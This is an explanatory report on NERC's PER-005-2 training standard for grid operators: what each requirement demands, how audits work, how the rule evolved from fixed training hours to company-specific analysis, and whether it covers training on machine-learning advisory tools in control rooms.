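# Training grid operators under NERC standard PER-005 when control rooms adopt machine-learning advisory tools

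## Grid operators, their training rules and the tools that advise them

PER-005-2, *Operations Personnel Training*, is a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grid. It governs how grid companies train the people who run that grid. NERC standards bind US companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, has approved them. Under PER-005-2, each company lists the real-time tasks its own operators perform that affect reliability, bases its training on that list, and checks that every operator can do the listed tasks assigned to them. The standard doesn't name any particular software or set a number of training hours. Control rooms are adopting advisory tools built with machine learning, which learn patterns from past data instead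 of following rules an engineer wrote. Operators have to decide how far to trust the output of these tools.

The grid here means the transmission system. The Congressional Research Service's *Evolving Electric Power Systems and Cybersecurity* (2021) defines it as the interconnected lines and equipment that carry electricity at high voltage from where it enters the network to where other systems take it over. Local distribution networks then bring it to homes and businesses. Transmission lines don't store electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Power also spreads over every available path according to physics, regardless of the route assumed in a contract, so someone has to monitor the system day and night.

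### A shift in the control room

That person is a System Operator, a control room employee who operates the grid, or directs its operation, in real time. The older official definition was someone who monitors and controls the system, which the team drafting PER-005-2 thought too vague and too narrow. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014), the filing that asked FERC to approve the standard, describes the job as constant monitoring and frequent intervention. The operator changes how the network is connected, raises or lowers the output of generators, shifts the loading on lines and sends field crews to do work by hand.

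Much of a shift is routine. An operator monitors the grid's frequency, which stays close to 60 hertz as long as generation matches demand, along with the voltage at substations, the flow on each major line and the generation held in reserve. Operators also work through switching programs, which are ordered lists of devices to open and close, to take equipment out of service for maintenance crews. Cassiadoro, an operations consultant, and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied this work for the US Department of Energy. Their report, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), points out that some of these repetitive tasks could do serious harm if an operator got them wrong, and that their monotony makes mistakes more likely.

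When a large power plant or a transmission line fails, the pace of work changes completely. One major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, and several quantities may leave their permitted range at once, each with its own deadline. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, operators typically have to act immediately on the most dangerous limits, within five minutes on a severe frequency deviation, and within thirty minutes on certain voltage limits. The operator has to decide which problem to treat first, often while waiting for a colleague at another company to provide some of the information needed.

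Operators have only three kinds of remedy. They can redispatch generation, ordering one plant to produce more and another to produce less so that the flows shift. They can open or close switches to reroute power, an option they underuse because their usual software doesn't work out which switching would help. They can also adjust load, which at the extreme means cutting off customers. Written procedures help, but an operator may need several in one event, some of them in conflict, and many give only general direction and leave the choice of action to experience. Operators also usually judge risk without software designed for it. The skill is therefore mostly mental, and consists of knowing what state the grid is in and how an action will change it.

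Some of the most important tasks rarely come up. An operator might spend a whole career without performing a particular emergency task, but still has to be able to do it on any shift.

### Three employers and the limits they watch

System Operators work for three kinds of organisation, and PER-005-2 gives each its own training duties and task list.

A Reliability Coordinator has the widest view and the highest authority. It oversees an area that usually includes many companies and can direct them to act when a problem in one place threatens another. A Balancing Authority keeps generation and demand matched within a metered area, which NERC (2012) describes in draft amendments to its rules as maintaining "Load-resource balance". Its operators maintain the operating reserve, the spare generation that covers a sudden loss. A Transmission Operator runs the lines and substations of a particular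 network, and its operators manage voltages, line loadings and switching.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, holds all three. Local control centres at companies such as PECO Energy carry out its instructions. Staff at these centres are not System Operators under NERC's definition, but PER-005-2 covers many of them through a separate requirement because they can act independently to protect equipment or people.

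All of these operators have to keep the grid within limits. A System Operating Limit is a bound on some quantity, such as the flow on a line or the voltage at a substation, that keeps the grid safe both now and after the next plausible failure. Because of that second condition, operators spend much of their effort on failures that haven't happened. In an invented example, two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts and each is carrying 600. Neither line is overloaded, but if one trips, the other will have to carry about 1,200. In the simplest version of the rule, the operator therefore has to reduce the combined flow to 1,000 beforehand.

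An Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL) is a limit whose violation could lead to instability or cascading outages, in which one failure overloads other equipment and the damage spreads across the region. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011) approved rules meant to ensure that Reliability Coordinators have the data to assess their areas and act promptly when the grid exceeds an IROL. A company with authority over equipment that has an IROL must give its operators emergency training on a simulation of the grid.

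### The energy management system

Operators see the grid only through the output of the energy management system (EMS), the control room software that collects measurements, estimates the state of the grid and tests what would happen if equipment failed. Utilities made these systems a priority after the 1965 blackout in the US Northeast.

The chain starts with telemetry, which brings in readings from substations and power plants and carries commands back. Readings are noisy, and some are missing or wrong. A program called the state estimator therefore looks for the set of voltages across the whole network, call it x, that fits the readings best. In the standard method it minimises

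J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that reading ought to be if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the typical error of the meter. A bad meter counts for less, and the fit fills in places with no working meter at all. The result is a complete model of the grid at that moment. Contingency analysis then takes the model, removes a line or a generator, recalculates the flows and voltages, and repeats this for the next item on a long list. Where the recalculated grid breaks a limit, the operator gets a warning.

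Long before anyone proposed machine learning for the control room, operators knew that this software could be wrong. An error in the network model can produce false alarms or, worse, hide a real violation. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that the models engineers use to set operating limits often differ from the models that detect violations of those limits. The applications also tend to run with little connection between them, so the operator has to combine information from several screens.

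### How a NERC standard becomes binding

NERC is a nongovernmental organisation whose power comes from the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In that act, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for users, owners and operators of the US grid and told FERC to certify an organisation to write them. FERC certified NERC in July 2006.

A drafting team, largely from the industry, writes the first draft of a standard. The draft goes out for public comment and then to a ballot of interested parties, and these steps are repeated as needed. If the draft passes, NERC's board votes on it, and NERC files the standard with FERC, which decides whether it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. FERC gives due weight to NERC's technical judgement. It can also order NERC to submit a new or changed standard, and much of PER-005-2 results from such orders.

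Revising the standard takes years. Informal work on PER-005-2 began in February 2013. The third ballot passed with about 75% approval, NERC's board adopted the text in February 2014, and FERC approved it that June. Companies then had two years to prepare before the standard took effect in the US on 1 July 2016. British Columbia adopted the same standard on its own schedule, and the provincial utilities commission enforces it there. Anyone who wants operators to learn about machine-learning tools can either argue that the present text already covers this training or seek another revision.

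Once a standard is in force, companies have to prove that they follow it. Compliance is checked through methods that include scheduled audits, spot checks, investigations, complaints, and companies' own certifications and reports of their lapses. For PER-005-2, a company keeps its evidence for three years or from its last audit, whichever period is longer. The evidence is mostly documents: the task list and the method behind it, training materials, attendance records, and check sheets with an operator's name, a task and a date.

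NERC attaches two ratings to each requirement to guide enforcement. A risk factor reflects how much a breach could affect the grid, and a severity level reflects how far the company fell short of the requirement. For example, having no task list is a severe violation, while skipping the yearly review of the list is a moderate one. For a fine, NERC sets a base penalty under its sanction guidelines and then applies adjustment factors.

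### The systematic approach to training

PER-005-2 requires companies to use a method called the systematic approach to training, but leaves most of the content to them. Companies analyze the job to determine what training it requires, then design, develop, deliver and evaluate that training in a repeating cycle. NERC allows any version of the method that determines what skills and knowledge the position needs, what training will provide them, whether the trainee can then do the job, and whether the training works or needs to change.

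The usual version has five phases. In a warehouse that trains forklift drivers, for example, the trainers begin the analysis phase by watching the job and listing its tasks, such as loading a trailer or stacking a pallet on a high rack, along with what a driver must know to do each one. In the design phase, they turn each task into a testable objective, such as placing a pallet on the third shelf within two minutes without touching the frame. They prepare the lesson and lay out the practice course during development, then teach the drivers during implementation. For evaluation, they check the damage log some months later and find that drivers keep hitting racks while reversing with a tall load. Nobody taught drivers to reverse with a blocked view because it was never on the task list. The trainers add it and start the cycle again.

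The method came from the US military. Florida State University developed the five-phase model for the Army in 1975, and it is widely known as ADDIE, after the initials of the phases. US nuclear plants adopted the method after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where investigators found serious faults in the operators' training. The reading list at the back of NERC's PER-005-2 reflects both the military and nuclear histories. It includes the Florida State model and three handbooks from the Department of Energy, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites.

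The previous standard, PER-005-1, required at least 32 hours of emergency operations training for each System Operator every twelve months. PER-005-2 removed that minimum. Its drafters argued that a single figure for everyone contradicts a method in which each company uses its own analysis to work out how much emergency training its operators need. Companies must still train their operators for emergencies, but the amount now depends on the analysis. If the analysts miss a task in this first phase, or describe it too narrowly, it can drop out of the training without anyone deciding that it should, as reversing did in the warehouse.

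### Advisory tools

An advisory tool is software, here usually a learned model, that gives a forecast, warning or recommendation to an operator, who decides what to do. It might predict tomorrow's wind generation or estimate whether an alarm is genuine. Other control room software acts by itself. Automatic generation control, for instance, sends generators small corrections all day, without individual approval, to hold frequency and scheduled exchanges with neighbouring areas. How well an operator's review of an advisory tool's output protects the grid depends on whether the operator can tell when the output is wrong. The distinction between advisory and automatic tools can be less clear in practice, because an operator with only a minute to decide and no other source of information may have little choice but to accept the recommendation.

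Contingency analysis is also advisory in this sense, but it calculates its warnings from an explicit model of the network, so an engineer can trace a strange result to a wrong line rating or a misreported switch. A learned model is trained on examples, and it may do well on days that resemble them and badly on other days, with no obvious sign that anything has changed.

Cassiadoro and colleagues expected better tools to help operators find trouble early, but set two conditions. Operators would need significant training in how the tools work, enough to check the outputs and deal with failures. A tool would also have to let operators take manual control when it malfunctions, which helps only if they can still run the grid without it.

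Each condition raises a question on which people disagree. One, as much legal as practical, is whether PER-005-2 as it stands requires companies to train their operators in how machine-learning advisory tools fail. The other, which would remain under any rule, is whether simulator practice preserves operators' skill at running the grid by hand when software does more of the work shift after shift.

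## What PER-005-2 requires, clause by clause

PER-005-2 is sixteen pages long. Its training duties are all in six Requirements, R1 to R6, each paired with a Measure, M1 to M6, that lists the records a company must have ready for inspection. Together, the Requirements and Measures take up little more than four pages. The other pages cover which companies the standard applies to, how NERC grades a breach, and what the drafters intended.

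Much of the standard depends on the phrase "BES company-specific Real-time reliability-related tasks". BES is the Bulk Electric System, NERC's name for the high-voltage grid that its standards cover. "Real-time" limits the tasks to running the grid as it is now, which excludes longer-term planning. The standard doesn't define "reliability-related". In Alberta, which has its own version of the standard, each company must write its own definition of these tasks before listing them, according to the *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, a checklist from AESO, which runs the province's grid.

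| Requirement | Who is bound | Whose training | How often | Risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reliability Coordinators, Balancing Authorities, Transmission Operators | System Operators | List review and programme evaluation each calendar year | Medium |
| R2 | Transmission Owners whose staff can operate the grid independently | Those staff | As R1 | Medium |
| R3 | Every company under R1 or R2 | Staff under R1 or R2 | At least once per task, and again if the task changes | High |
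| R4 | Companies under R1 or R2 with IROL responsibilities | Staff under R1 or R2 | No stated interval | Medium |
| R5 | Reliability Coordinators, Balancing Authorities, Transmission Operators | Operations support staff | Evaluation each calendar year | Medium |
| R6 | Generator Operators with a central dispatch centre | Certain dispatchers | Evaluation each calendar year | Medium |

R3, which requires a check that operators can do their tasks, is the only Requirement with a high risk factor. It applies only to tasks on the company's list, and the Requirement to make that list has a medium risk factor. A company therefore doesn't breach R3 by failing to check operators on a task it left off the list.

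### R1 and R2: the task list and the programme built on it

R1 requires a systematic approach to training System Operators and has four parts. Part 1.1 requires the company to list its reliability-related tasks using "a defined and documented methodology", then review the list each calendar year and update it if necessary. Part 1.2 requires training materials based on the list, and part 1.3 requires the company to deliver the training according to its programme. Under part 1.4, the company must evaluate the programme each calendar year and make any changes it identifies as needed.

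The standard contains no official task list against which an auditor could check a company's own. NERC's *Draft Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, dated January 2014, five months before FERC approved the standard, has the auditor check that the company followed its own method. Suppose shift supervisors score each candidate task from one to ten for the harm a mistake could do, and the company lists everything above five. If they give "notice that the wind forecast has gone wrong" a four, the company can leave it off the list and still have followed its method. An auditor could object that the method itself is poor, since the worksheet also has auditors consider whether the company assessed its training needs, but that is harder to prove than a missing document.

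The rest of an R1 audit mostly involves tracing records. The auditor reads a sample of training materials to see whether they support the task list, then picks System Operators from an organisation chart and looks for their names in the attendance logs. For the yearly evaluation, the Measures allow instructor observations, feedback from trainees or supervisors, course evaluations, test results or internal audits. The auditor then checks that the training programme includes the changes the company identified. The training staff can be outside contractors.

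The worksheet counts a calendar year from 1 January to 31 December, so a company that reviewed its list in January 2026 could leave the next yearly review until December 2027, 23 months later. A new forecasting tool could be in daily use for most of that time before the company had to review the list again.

Part 1.4 of R1 requires a company to make any training change that its own evaluation identifies as needed. The standard never mentions forecasting models, but if feedback from a simulator session leads the evaluators to conclude that operators need to learn when such a model goes wrong, the company must provide that training. Part 1.4 does not require it unless the evaluators reach that conclusion.

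R2 repeats these duties almost word for word for Transmission Owners, the companies that own lines and substations. It applies only if the owner has staff who can act independently to operate or direct the operation of its part of the grid in real time. These staff work in local control centres such as PECO's. The standard excludes field switching personnel, who operate equipment on site. Each owner writes its own task list, so the owner and the Transmission Operator whose instructions it carries out may describe the same switching job differently.

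### R3: checking that people can do the tasks

R3 requires a company to verify, at least once, that its staff can perform each listed task assigned to them. Acceptable evidence includes a record of the person's capability with a name and date, a supervisor's check sheet for a completed task, or the results of a learning assessment. R3 does not specify how to check, so a supervisor might watch the operator during a shift, or an instructor might set the task on a simulator. A written test could also count as a learning assessment, although it is weaker evidence of how the operator would cope with several alarms at once.

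R3 requires the check "at least once," which is a low minimum. An operator who passed in 2016 doesn't need another check under R3 unless the task changes. A new or modified task requires a check within six months. R3 sets no explicit deadline for a recruit's first check. AESO has its auditors confirm that the check came before the operator began doing the task independently, or before the standard took effect. That is a sensible reading of a rule about people assigned to tasks, but NERC's text doesn't state it explicitly.

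### R4: emergency training on a simulation

R4 is the only Requirement that prescribes a training technology. It applies to any company under R1 or R2 that has authority or control over equipment with an established IROL, or that has set up protection systems or operating guides to deal with IROL violations. Protection systems automatically disconnect equipment when something goes wrong, and operating guides are written instructions for operators. A company that meets neither condition has no duty under R4, however many customers it serves, though its own analysis under R1 may still lead it to use a simulator. A company that meets either condition for the first time has 12 months to comply.

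R4 requires training in emergency operations that uses a simulator, "virtual technology, or other technology that replicates the operational behavior of the BES". It doesn't mention the control room's displays or software, so a simulation that accurately reproduces the grid's flows and voltages but leaves out the company's advisory tools appears to comply.

R4 doesn't set an interval between sessions or a minimum length. A company would find it hard to defend giving an operator only one session in a career, even though R4 alone seems to allow it, because R1 also requires the company to show that it worked out what training its operators need. AESO likewise tells its auditors that the rule sets no minimum number of simulation hours and that the systematic approach determines the amount.

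The company also largely chooses the subject of the exercise. In its rationale for R4, NERC notes that the Requirement doesn't call for training on IROLs. A company falls under R4 if it has an IROL, but its operators could spend the session on another emergency, such as restoring power after a blackout. Under the draft NERC worksheet, auditors read the training materials, interview staff to confirm that the technology replicated the grid, and check a sample of operators against attendance logs.

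### R5 and R6: people who support or receive instructions

R5 covers Operations Support Personnel at Reliability Coordinators, Balancing Authorities and Transmission Operators. These people directly support real-time operations by coordinating or assessing outages for the current or next day, determining operating limits, or preparing operating nomograms. A nomogram is a chart of safe combinations of operating conditions, such as how much power one line can carry at each level of flow on another. The definition does not cover staff who maintain the EMS.

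Support staff must learn how their work affects the tasks on the R1 list. For example, an engineer who sets the limit on a line would learn what the operator has to do when the flow exceeds it. The engineer doesn't have to be able to do the operator's job, and R3's check doesn't apply. Auditors ask for a list of these staff, the tasks their work affects, attendance logs and proof of a yearly evaluation.

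Job titles vary between companies, so deciding who counts takes some judgement. PJM and a group of other grid operators asked FERC to confirm that companies could decide this themselves. In its *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), FERC agreed that they should use "reasonable discretion" within the definition. A company in doubt could consult NERC or its Regional Entity, one of the bodies that help NERC enforce the standards.

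R6 applies to Generator Operators, the companies that run power plants, but covers only certain dispatchers at their central dispatch centres. Suppose a company runs five gas plants from one desk, and its Balancing Authority orders 200 megawatts more. R6 covers the dispatcher if they can decide which plants will provide the power and instruct those plants. It does not cover dispatchers who pass the order on unchanged, or the operators at the plants.

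These dispatchers need training in how their work affects the reliable operation of the grid, in both normal and emergency conditions. The company must use a systematic approach and evaluate the training each calendar year. R6 doesn't require a task list or a check of each person's ability, so an audit can establish that a dispatcher completed the training without the company having to show what the dispatcher can do.

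### Binding text and attached guidance

The Requirements, Measures and compliance tables are followed by application guidelines and then the drafters' rationale. The rationale first appeared in text boxes beside the draft Requirements, and NERC moved it to the back after its board adopted the standard. Neither part is binding, but people who disagree about what PER-005-2 means often need them, because the Requirements use the term "systematic approach" without defining it. Only the guidelines describe what such an approach must determine, from the skills a task needs to whether the training works.

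The guidelines also advise companies on how to write a performance standard for a task, so that an operator and a supervisor can agree on whether the operator has done it. The standard should describe a result they can measure or observe, such as the operator's speed or accuracy. In one example, the operator must respond to a breach of a System Operating Limit by using the correct procedure to bring the loading back within normal limits. A company can ignore this advice and still comply. But if it writes "monitor the system" with no measure of success, it will have a poor basis for training and a check that almost anyone could pass.

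The drafters also give their reason for dropping the 32-hour minimum in the rationale, which is only commentary. The binding text sets no required number of training hours and requires a systematic approach to training.

NERC tells auditors to rely on the standard where it differs from the audit worksheet, and auditors can ask for evidence that the worksheet doesn't list. Under the draft worksheet, they look for the basic steps of a systematic approach to training, but they aren't supposed to test a programme against ADDIE or any other specific framework. The depth of an audit varies with risk, from leaving a Requirement out altogether to reading every operator's training records.

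In its 2014 comments to FERC, PJM objected to this whole way of checking and called the standard unnecessary and potentially ineffective. It argued that PER-005-2 would put the emphasis on individuals' records, single pieces of training content and other administrative documents, and proposed accreditation instead, which would judge the training programme and its controls. FERC replied that a company could use an accredited programme as long as it also met every Requirement, but anything fundamentally different would need a new or revised standard. PJM had a point about the evidence, since attendance logs are easy to audit but are weak evidence that a course covered the right things, although an accreditor would also have had to decide what the right things were.

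### What the Requirements leave out

The Requirements set no minimum hours for any type of training, no frequency for simulation, no pass mark and no list of tasks that every company must include.

The requirements don't mention software tools, automation or machine learning either. The only technology they require is the simulation in R4. R4 does mention protection systems, which act automatically, but only to identify which companies need simulation training. Operators have no explicit duty to learn how those systems or the EMS work. Any training in a tool's behaviour has to come through the company's task list or a change identified in its yearly evaluation.

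PER-006-1, a separate NERC training standard for staff who control generating plants in real time, names the equipment they must understand. As FERC describes it, they must be trained in how protection systems and remedial action schemes work when these affect their plant's output. A remedial action scheme automatically responds to a particular grid condition, for instance by disconnecting a generator. The contrast with PER-005-2 suggests that it was not meant to require training in any particular tool. The contrast doesn't settle whether the R1 task list can bring a tool into PER-005-2 training indirectly, because plant staff have no such list.

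PER-005-2 doesn't cover licensing either. Another standard, PER-003-2, requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. A certificate shows minimum competence in the general job, while the company's own training covers the tasks, procedures and software of its control room.

### Coverage and current status

The latest estimate of the standard's coverage comes from FERC's October 2024 request to renew its authority to collect the associated paperwork. The estimate includes 12 Reliability Coordinators, 98 Balancing Authorities, 165 Transmission Operators, 324 Transmission Owners and 1,028 Generator Operators, or 1,627 registrations in all. The number of companies is smaller because one company can hold several registrations. In 2014, for example, 337 Transmission Owner and 848 Generator Operator registrations belonged to 1,050 separate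 entities. Some Transmission Owners and Generator Operators also have no staff covered by R2 or R6.

FERC put the burden at 52,064 hours and about $3.1 million a year, or 32 hours and roughly $1,900 per registration. The 32 hours match the old 32-hour training rule only by coincidence. The estimate covers evaluating and updating programmes and keeping records, but not the time operators spend in training, so the true cost of compliance for a large control room must be far higher. In the same filing, FERC says that reliability standards don't cover the use of improved technology and leave it to each company. FERC was answering a question about using information technology to reduce paperwork, so this isn't a ruling on advisory tools.

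PER-005-2 was still the current version in late August 2026, with no sign of a successor. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the Regional Entity for Texas, listed the NERC projects then out for comment or ballot and the standards due to take effect through 2029. Neither list included PER-005 or any other standard on training grid operators. New Brunswick's utilities regulator, NBEUB, also still listed PER-005-2 in a table with entries as recent as 27 August. A project in early drafting might not appear in these sources, but revising a standard takes years, so a replacement is very unlikely to have taken effect by December 2026.

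In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for large computational loads by the end of the year. Mali (2026) described the resulting project to PJM's operations subcommittee in *Reliability Compliance Update*. The project deals with data centres and cryptocurrency mines as customers that draw power from the grid, not with computing tools used in control rooms. The standards it would create or change cover those loads and the connection of facilities, but not operator training.

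NERC was also consulting on changes to how it writes standards, with a ballot due from 16 to 26 October. Those changes could affect how any future revision of PER-005-2 proceeds. Until the standard is revised, a company has to use the 2014 text to determine whether its operators must learn how an advisory tool fails.

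## How the training rules changed from 2004 to 2016

The rules on emergency training first required a fixed number of days a year for every System Operator. Later, for about three years, companies had to provide a fixed number of hours and also follow an analysis of what their own operators needed. NERC then removed the fixed number of hours but still required the analysis.

### What investigators found after the 2003 blackout

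On 14 August 2003, a blackout that started in Ohio spread across the US Midwest and Northeast and into Ontario, affecting an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. A joint US-Canadian task force investigated, and FERC's proposed rule *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010) summarises its findings on training. Some grid operators had not been trained well enough to recognise and respond to an emergency. This contributed to their failure to declare one before the blackout began to spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

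The task force also reviewed earlier large blackouts in North America and found inadequate training there too. Investigators of those blackouts had recommended regular retraining, full-scale simulators and written criteria for recognizing when a grid is under stress. Nobody was required to follow these recommendations because reliability standards were still voluntary.

In one of its recommendations, the task force urged NERC to require training so that operators, IT support staff and their supervisors could "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". Neither PER-005-1 nor PER-005-2 contains that wording or anything close to it.

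The findings that FERC summarises don't include a number of training days. The five-day rule that followed probably came from NERC's own 2004 recommendations, although FERC doesn't make that connection in its history of the rule.

### Five days a year

In March 2007, FERC approved 83 NERC standards in Order 693. One of them, PER-002-0, required Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities to give their operating staff at least five days of emergency training each year, using realistic simulations. A companion standard, PER-004-1, set the same minimum for Reliability Coordinators. PER-002-0 also required a plan for initial and continuing training, and trainers who knew both how the grid works and how to teach.

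FERC approved PER-002-0 but ordered NERC to improve it. NERC had to state what the training for each job should achieve, fit programmes to the job and the individual, and adopt a systematic approach to training. It also had to extend the standard to more people, including local control centre operators, some generator dispatchers and the engineers who set operating limits. Companies that controlled a significant share of generation and demand would have to use simulators. FERC let this requirement depend on a company's size and role because simulators were expensive.

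FERC also told NERC to find out whether anyone could measure how well the training worked, and to consider whether staff who maintain the EMS needed mandatory training, but it didn't require a change on either matter. FERC's list of changes didn't include abolishing the five days.

### From five days to 32 hours

NERC was already working on a replacement. It first asked for comments on the idea in December 2004 and published five drafts between 2006 and 2008, according to the project history in its *System Personnel Training*. By the second draft, in August 2007, the five days had become 32 hours a year. NERC's *Comment Form* (2007) noted that a draft standard on restoring the grid after a blackout included the same 32 hours, and asked companies which standard should keep them. It didn't ask whether 32 was the right number or explain where the number came from.

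NERC filed the finished standard, PER-005-1, with FERC in September 2009. According to FERC's summary of the filing, NERC said only that the new hours requirement addressed the old five-day requirement. The summary does not include a conversion from days to hours. Five eight-hour days would be 40 hours, so the new 32-hour minimum would be a fifth lower. NERC may have been counting only instruction time, since 32 hours over five days is 6.4 hours a day.

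The kind of training changed along with the amount. PER-002-0 had called for realistic simulations throughout. Under PER-005-1 a company could fill the 32 hours with drills, exercises or other training. Only companies with IROL responsibilities had to use simulation technology, and the standard set no minimum time for it. PJM complained in NERC's *Consideration of Comments on 4th Draft of System Personnel Training Standard* (2008) that five minutes of simulation would satisfy the rule. CenterPoint Energy, a utility, worried that the rule could be read to require all 32 hours on a simulator. A group of reliability coordination staff in western North America suggested that each company set its own number of simulation hours based on its yearly evaluation. NERC later made much the same argument about emergency training as a whole.

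The second draft of PER-005-1 told every company to start from the same NERC-written task list and mark the tasks its own operators performed. NERC removed the list after companies objected. When the standard went to a ballot in late 2008, several companies in the Southern Company group voted against it, partly because it no longer gave any guidance on what counted as a company-specific reliability-related task. They expected auditors to keep disagreeing with companies about what belonged on the companies' lists. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Initial Ballot* (2008), the drafters replied that they couldn't settle how auditors would behave. They intended only that each company have a list of tasks that were specific to it and related to reliability.

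PPL, a Pennsylvania utility group, voted no for a different reason. It thought the systematic approach would take scarce trainers away from teaching because they would have to document every step of the process, and that operators might get fewer hours of training. The 32-hour minimum limited how far emergency training could fall.

### Hours and analysis together

FERC approved PER-005-1 in November 2010 through Order 742, following a proposal that June. Both documents are titled *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010). None of the 28 commenters opposed approval.

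FERC had been concerned that some explicit duties in the old standards, including the duty to use competent trainers, would be lost under the general phrase "systematic approach". It decided that any systematic approach already includes competent trainers and continual training, so both remained enforceable. NERC offered to consider restoring the explicit requirement for competent trainers in a later version, but R1 of PER-005-2 doesn't include it.

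Order 742 also explains that a training plan based on need should close the gap between the skills a task requires and those a particular operator already has, taking account of the operator's education and technical experience. Baltimore Gas and Electric wanted FERC to make everyone use the Department of Energy's training handbook, which would have given auditors a fixed method to check against. FERC called the handbook a particularly good model but left the choice to companies.

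The parts of PER-005-1 took effect at different times. Because FERC published Order 742 on 26 November 2010, the 32-hour rule started on 1 April 2011. Companies had two more years, until 1 April 2013, to write their task lists, build training on them and check their operators' abilities, and until 1 April 2014 to start the simulation training.

| Standard | FERC approval | Minimum emergency training | Simulation |
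|---|---|---|---|
| PER-002-0 | March 2007 | Five days a year | Realistic simulations for all of it |
| PER-005-1 | November 2010 | 32 hours every 12 months | Companies with IROL responsibilities only, no minimum time |
| PER-005-2 | June 2014 | None | Companies with IROL responsibilities only, no minimum time |

### NERC's case for dropping the hours

By the time the task-list rules took effect, NERC had begun informal work on their successor. NERC's *PER-005 White Paper* (2013) describes the work's purpose as addressing five outstanding FERC directives. Four were about groups of staff that the training rules might need to cover, and the fifth was about lead time for companies that became subject to the simulation rule later. The drafters also removed the 32-hour requirement, which FERC hadn't asked them to do. In its 2014 petition, NERC described this change as the most substantive of its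 improvements beyond the directives.

NERC published the first formal draft in July 2013, less than four months after companies had to have task lists. In a response collected by NERC (2013), Arizona Public Service welcomed letting each utility identify its own training requirements in place of the fixed hours. Neither NERC nor the companies could have had much experience with mandatory analysis by then.

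In the petition, NERC argued that emergencies are a large part of many of operators' tasks, so a company that lists its tasks properly will include the emergency ones. The company must then use the analysis that R1 requires to determine how much emergency training those tasks call for, and how often. NERC therefore concluded that a separate minimum for emergency training was unnecessary.

The drafters' other objection was that a single number contradicts a systematic approach, because companies differ in how much risk they pose to the grid. This objection has some merit. Operators at a small Transmission Operator with a few lines and a simple restoration plan may well need less emergency practice than those at a Reliability Coordinator overseeing several states.

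But the 32-hour minimum conflicted with a company's analysis only if the analysis called for fewer hours. A company that found its operators needed 50 hours could give them 50 under PER-005-1. The petition doesn't report how many hours companies' analyses called for or identify a company for which 32 was too many. NERC supported removing the minimum only with reasoning about the method, although in the same petition it used records of past grid events to justify leaving EMS support staff out of the standard.

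In the third ballot, 74.63% of the weighted vote favoured the new standard, with a quorum of 79.12%. The vote was on the whole standard, including the new groups of staff it covered, so the figure doesn't show how many voters wanted to drop the 32-hour rule. FERC approved the new standard and the retirement of PER-005-1 that June, and the 32-hour rule ended when the new standard took effect in July 2016.

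### What the minimum had guaranteed

Under PER-005-1, a hypothetical company with 40 operators would have had to give each of them 32 hours of emergency training a year, or 1,280 hours in total. If its analysts decided that 20 hours each was enough, the total would fall to 800. An auditor could quickly find the breach of the old rule by adding up the attendance logs, but under PER-005-2 the auditor would have to fault the analysis or show that the company hadn't followed it.

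The old minimum also applied regardless of what the company thought. Emergency training is expensive because somebody has to cover the shift while an operator is in class, and the company that pays for it now also writes the analysis that sets the amount. That amount could be too low even if everyone acts in good faith, because the analysts may underrate an emergency that none of them has seen. The same company also carries out the yearly evaluation that might catch the mistake.

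A third benefit was time for subjects that don't fit on a task list. Ohio Valley Electric Corporation had argued in the 2008 comments that many emergency topics are about concepts rather than tasks, and that a task list wouldn't cover them all. The 32 hours only had to reflect emergency topics relevant to the company, so an instructor could probably have spent an afternoon on a misleading forecast during a storm and counted it, even if no listed task mentioned forecasts. A company can still run that session today, but it no longer has a required block of hours to fill.

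The 32-hour minimum didn't guarantee good training. Lectures on familiar procedures would have met it, and a company whose operators needed 60 hours might have been tempted to treat 32 as the target. NERC was right that an honest and careful analysis is a better guide to what operators need than a number chosen for the whole continent, but that doesn't rule out keeping the number as a backstop for companies whose analysis is poor. Keeping it would have meant some unnecessary training at low-risk companies, but NERC never estimated how much in its argument for the change.

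Comparing companies' emergency training hours before and after July 2016 would show whether they cut training, and by how much. PER-005-2 doesn't require companies to report these hours to NERC, so the figures would have to come from another source.

### The missing performance measures

The dispute over training hours would have mattered much less if NERC had had a good way to measure how well operators handled emergencies. In Order 693, FERC had asked for two feasibility studies, one on measuring whether a company's training programme worked and one on measuring whether the standard itself worked.

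In its 2009 filing NERC answered that each company's yearly evaluation was a meaningful assessment of its programme. It said real emergencies were too infrequent to provide useful ongoing measures. FERC wasn't satisfied, and in June 2010 it proposed ordering NERC to study measures for the standard as a whole. NorthWestern, a utility, suggested that NERC could use the operating data and incident reports that companies already collected, draw on organisations able to monitor how the companies beneath them responded, or test operators on a simulator against a standard set of problems.

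Most other commenters thought such measures unworkable or unnecessary. Platte River, a power authority, argued that comparisons between companies are unreliable because every network has a different layout and faces different situations. This is a serious objection to NorthWestern's first idea, although a shared set of simulator problems would address much of it.

In Order 742, FERC relented and accepted that measures for an individual standard such as PER-005-1 might be infeasible or at least impracticable. It only encouraged NERC to finish a general project on measuring the performance of its standards. The measures weren't among the five outstanding directives that NERC took up in 2013, and the Requirements of PER-005-2 don't include any. NERC therefore removed the fixed amount of training without replacing it with a common measure of training results.

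### Where hour counts survive

Operators must still complete a set number of hours to keep the NERC certificates that PER-003-2 requires. As of 2023, according to Bose, Podmore and Spanel, NERC offered four certificates for different combinations of roles, and each required 30 continuing education hours of simulation training. Operators could earn these hours through practice on a training simulator, emergency drills or tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an event without a working model of the grid.

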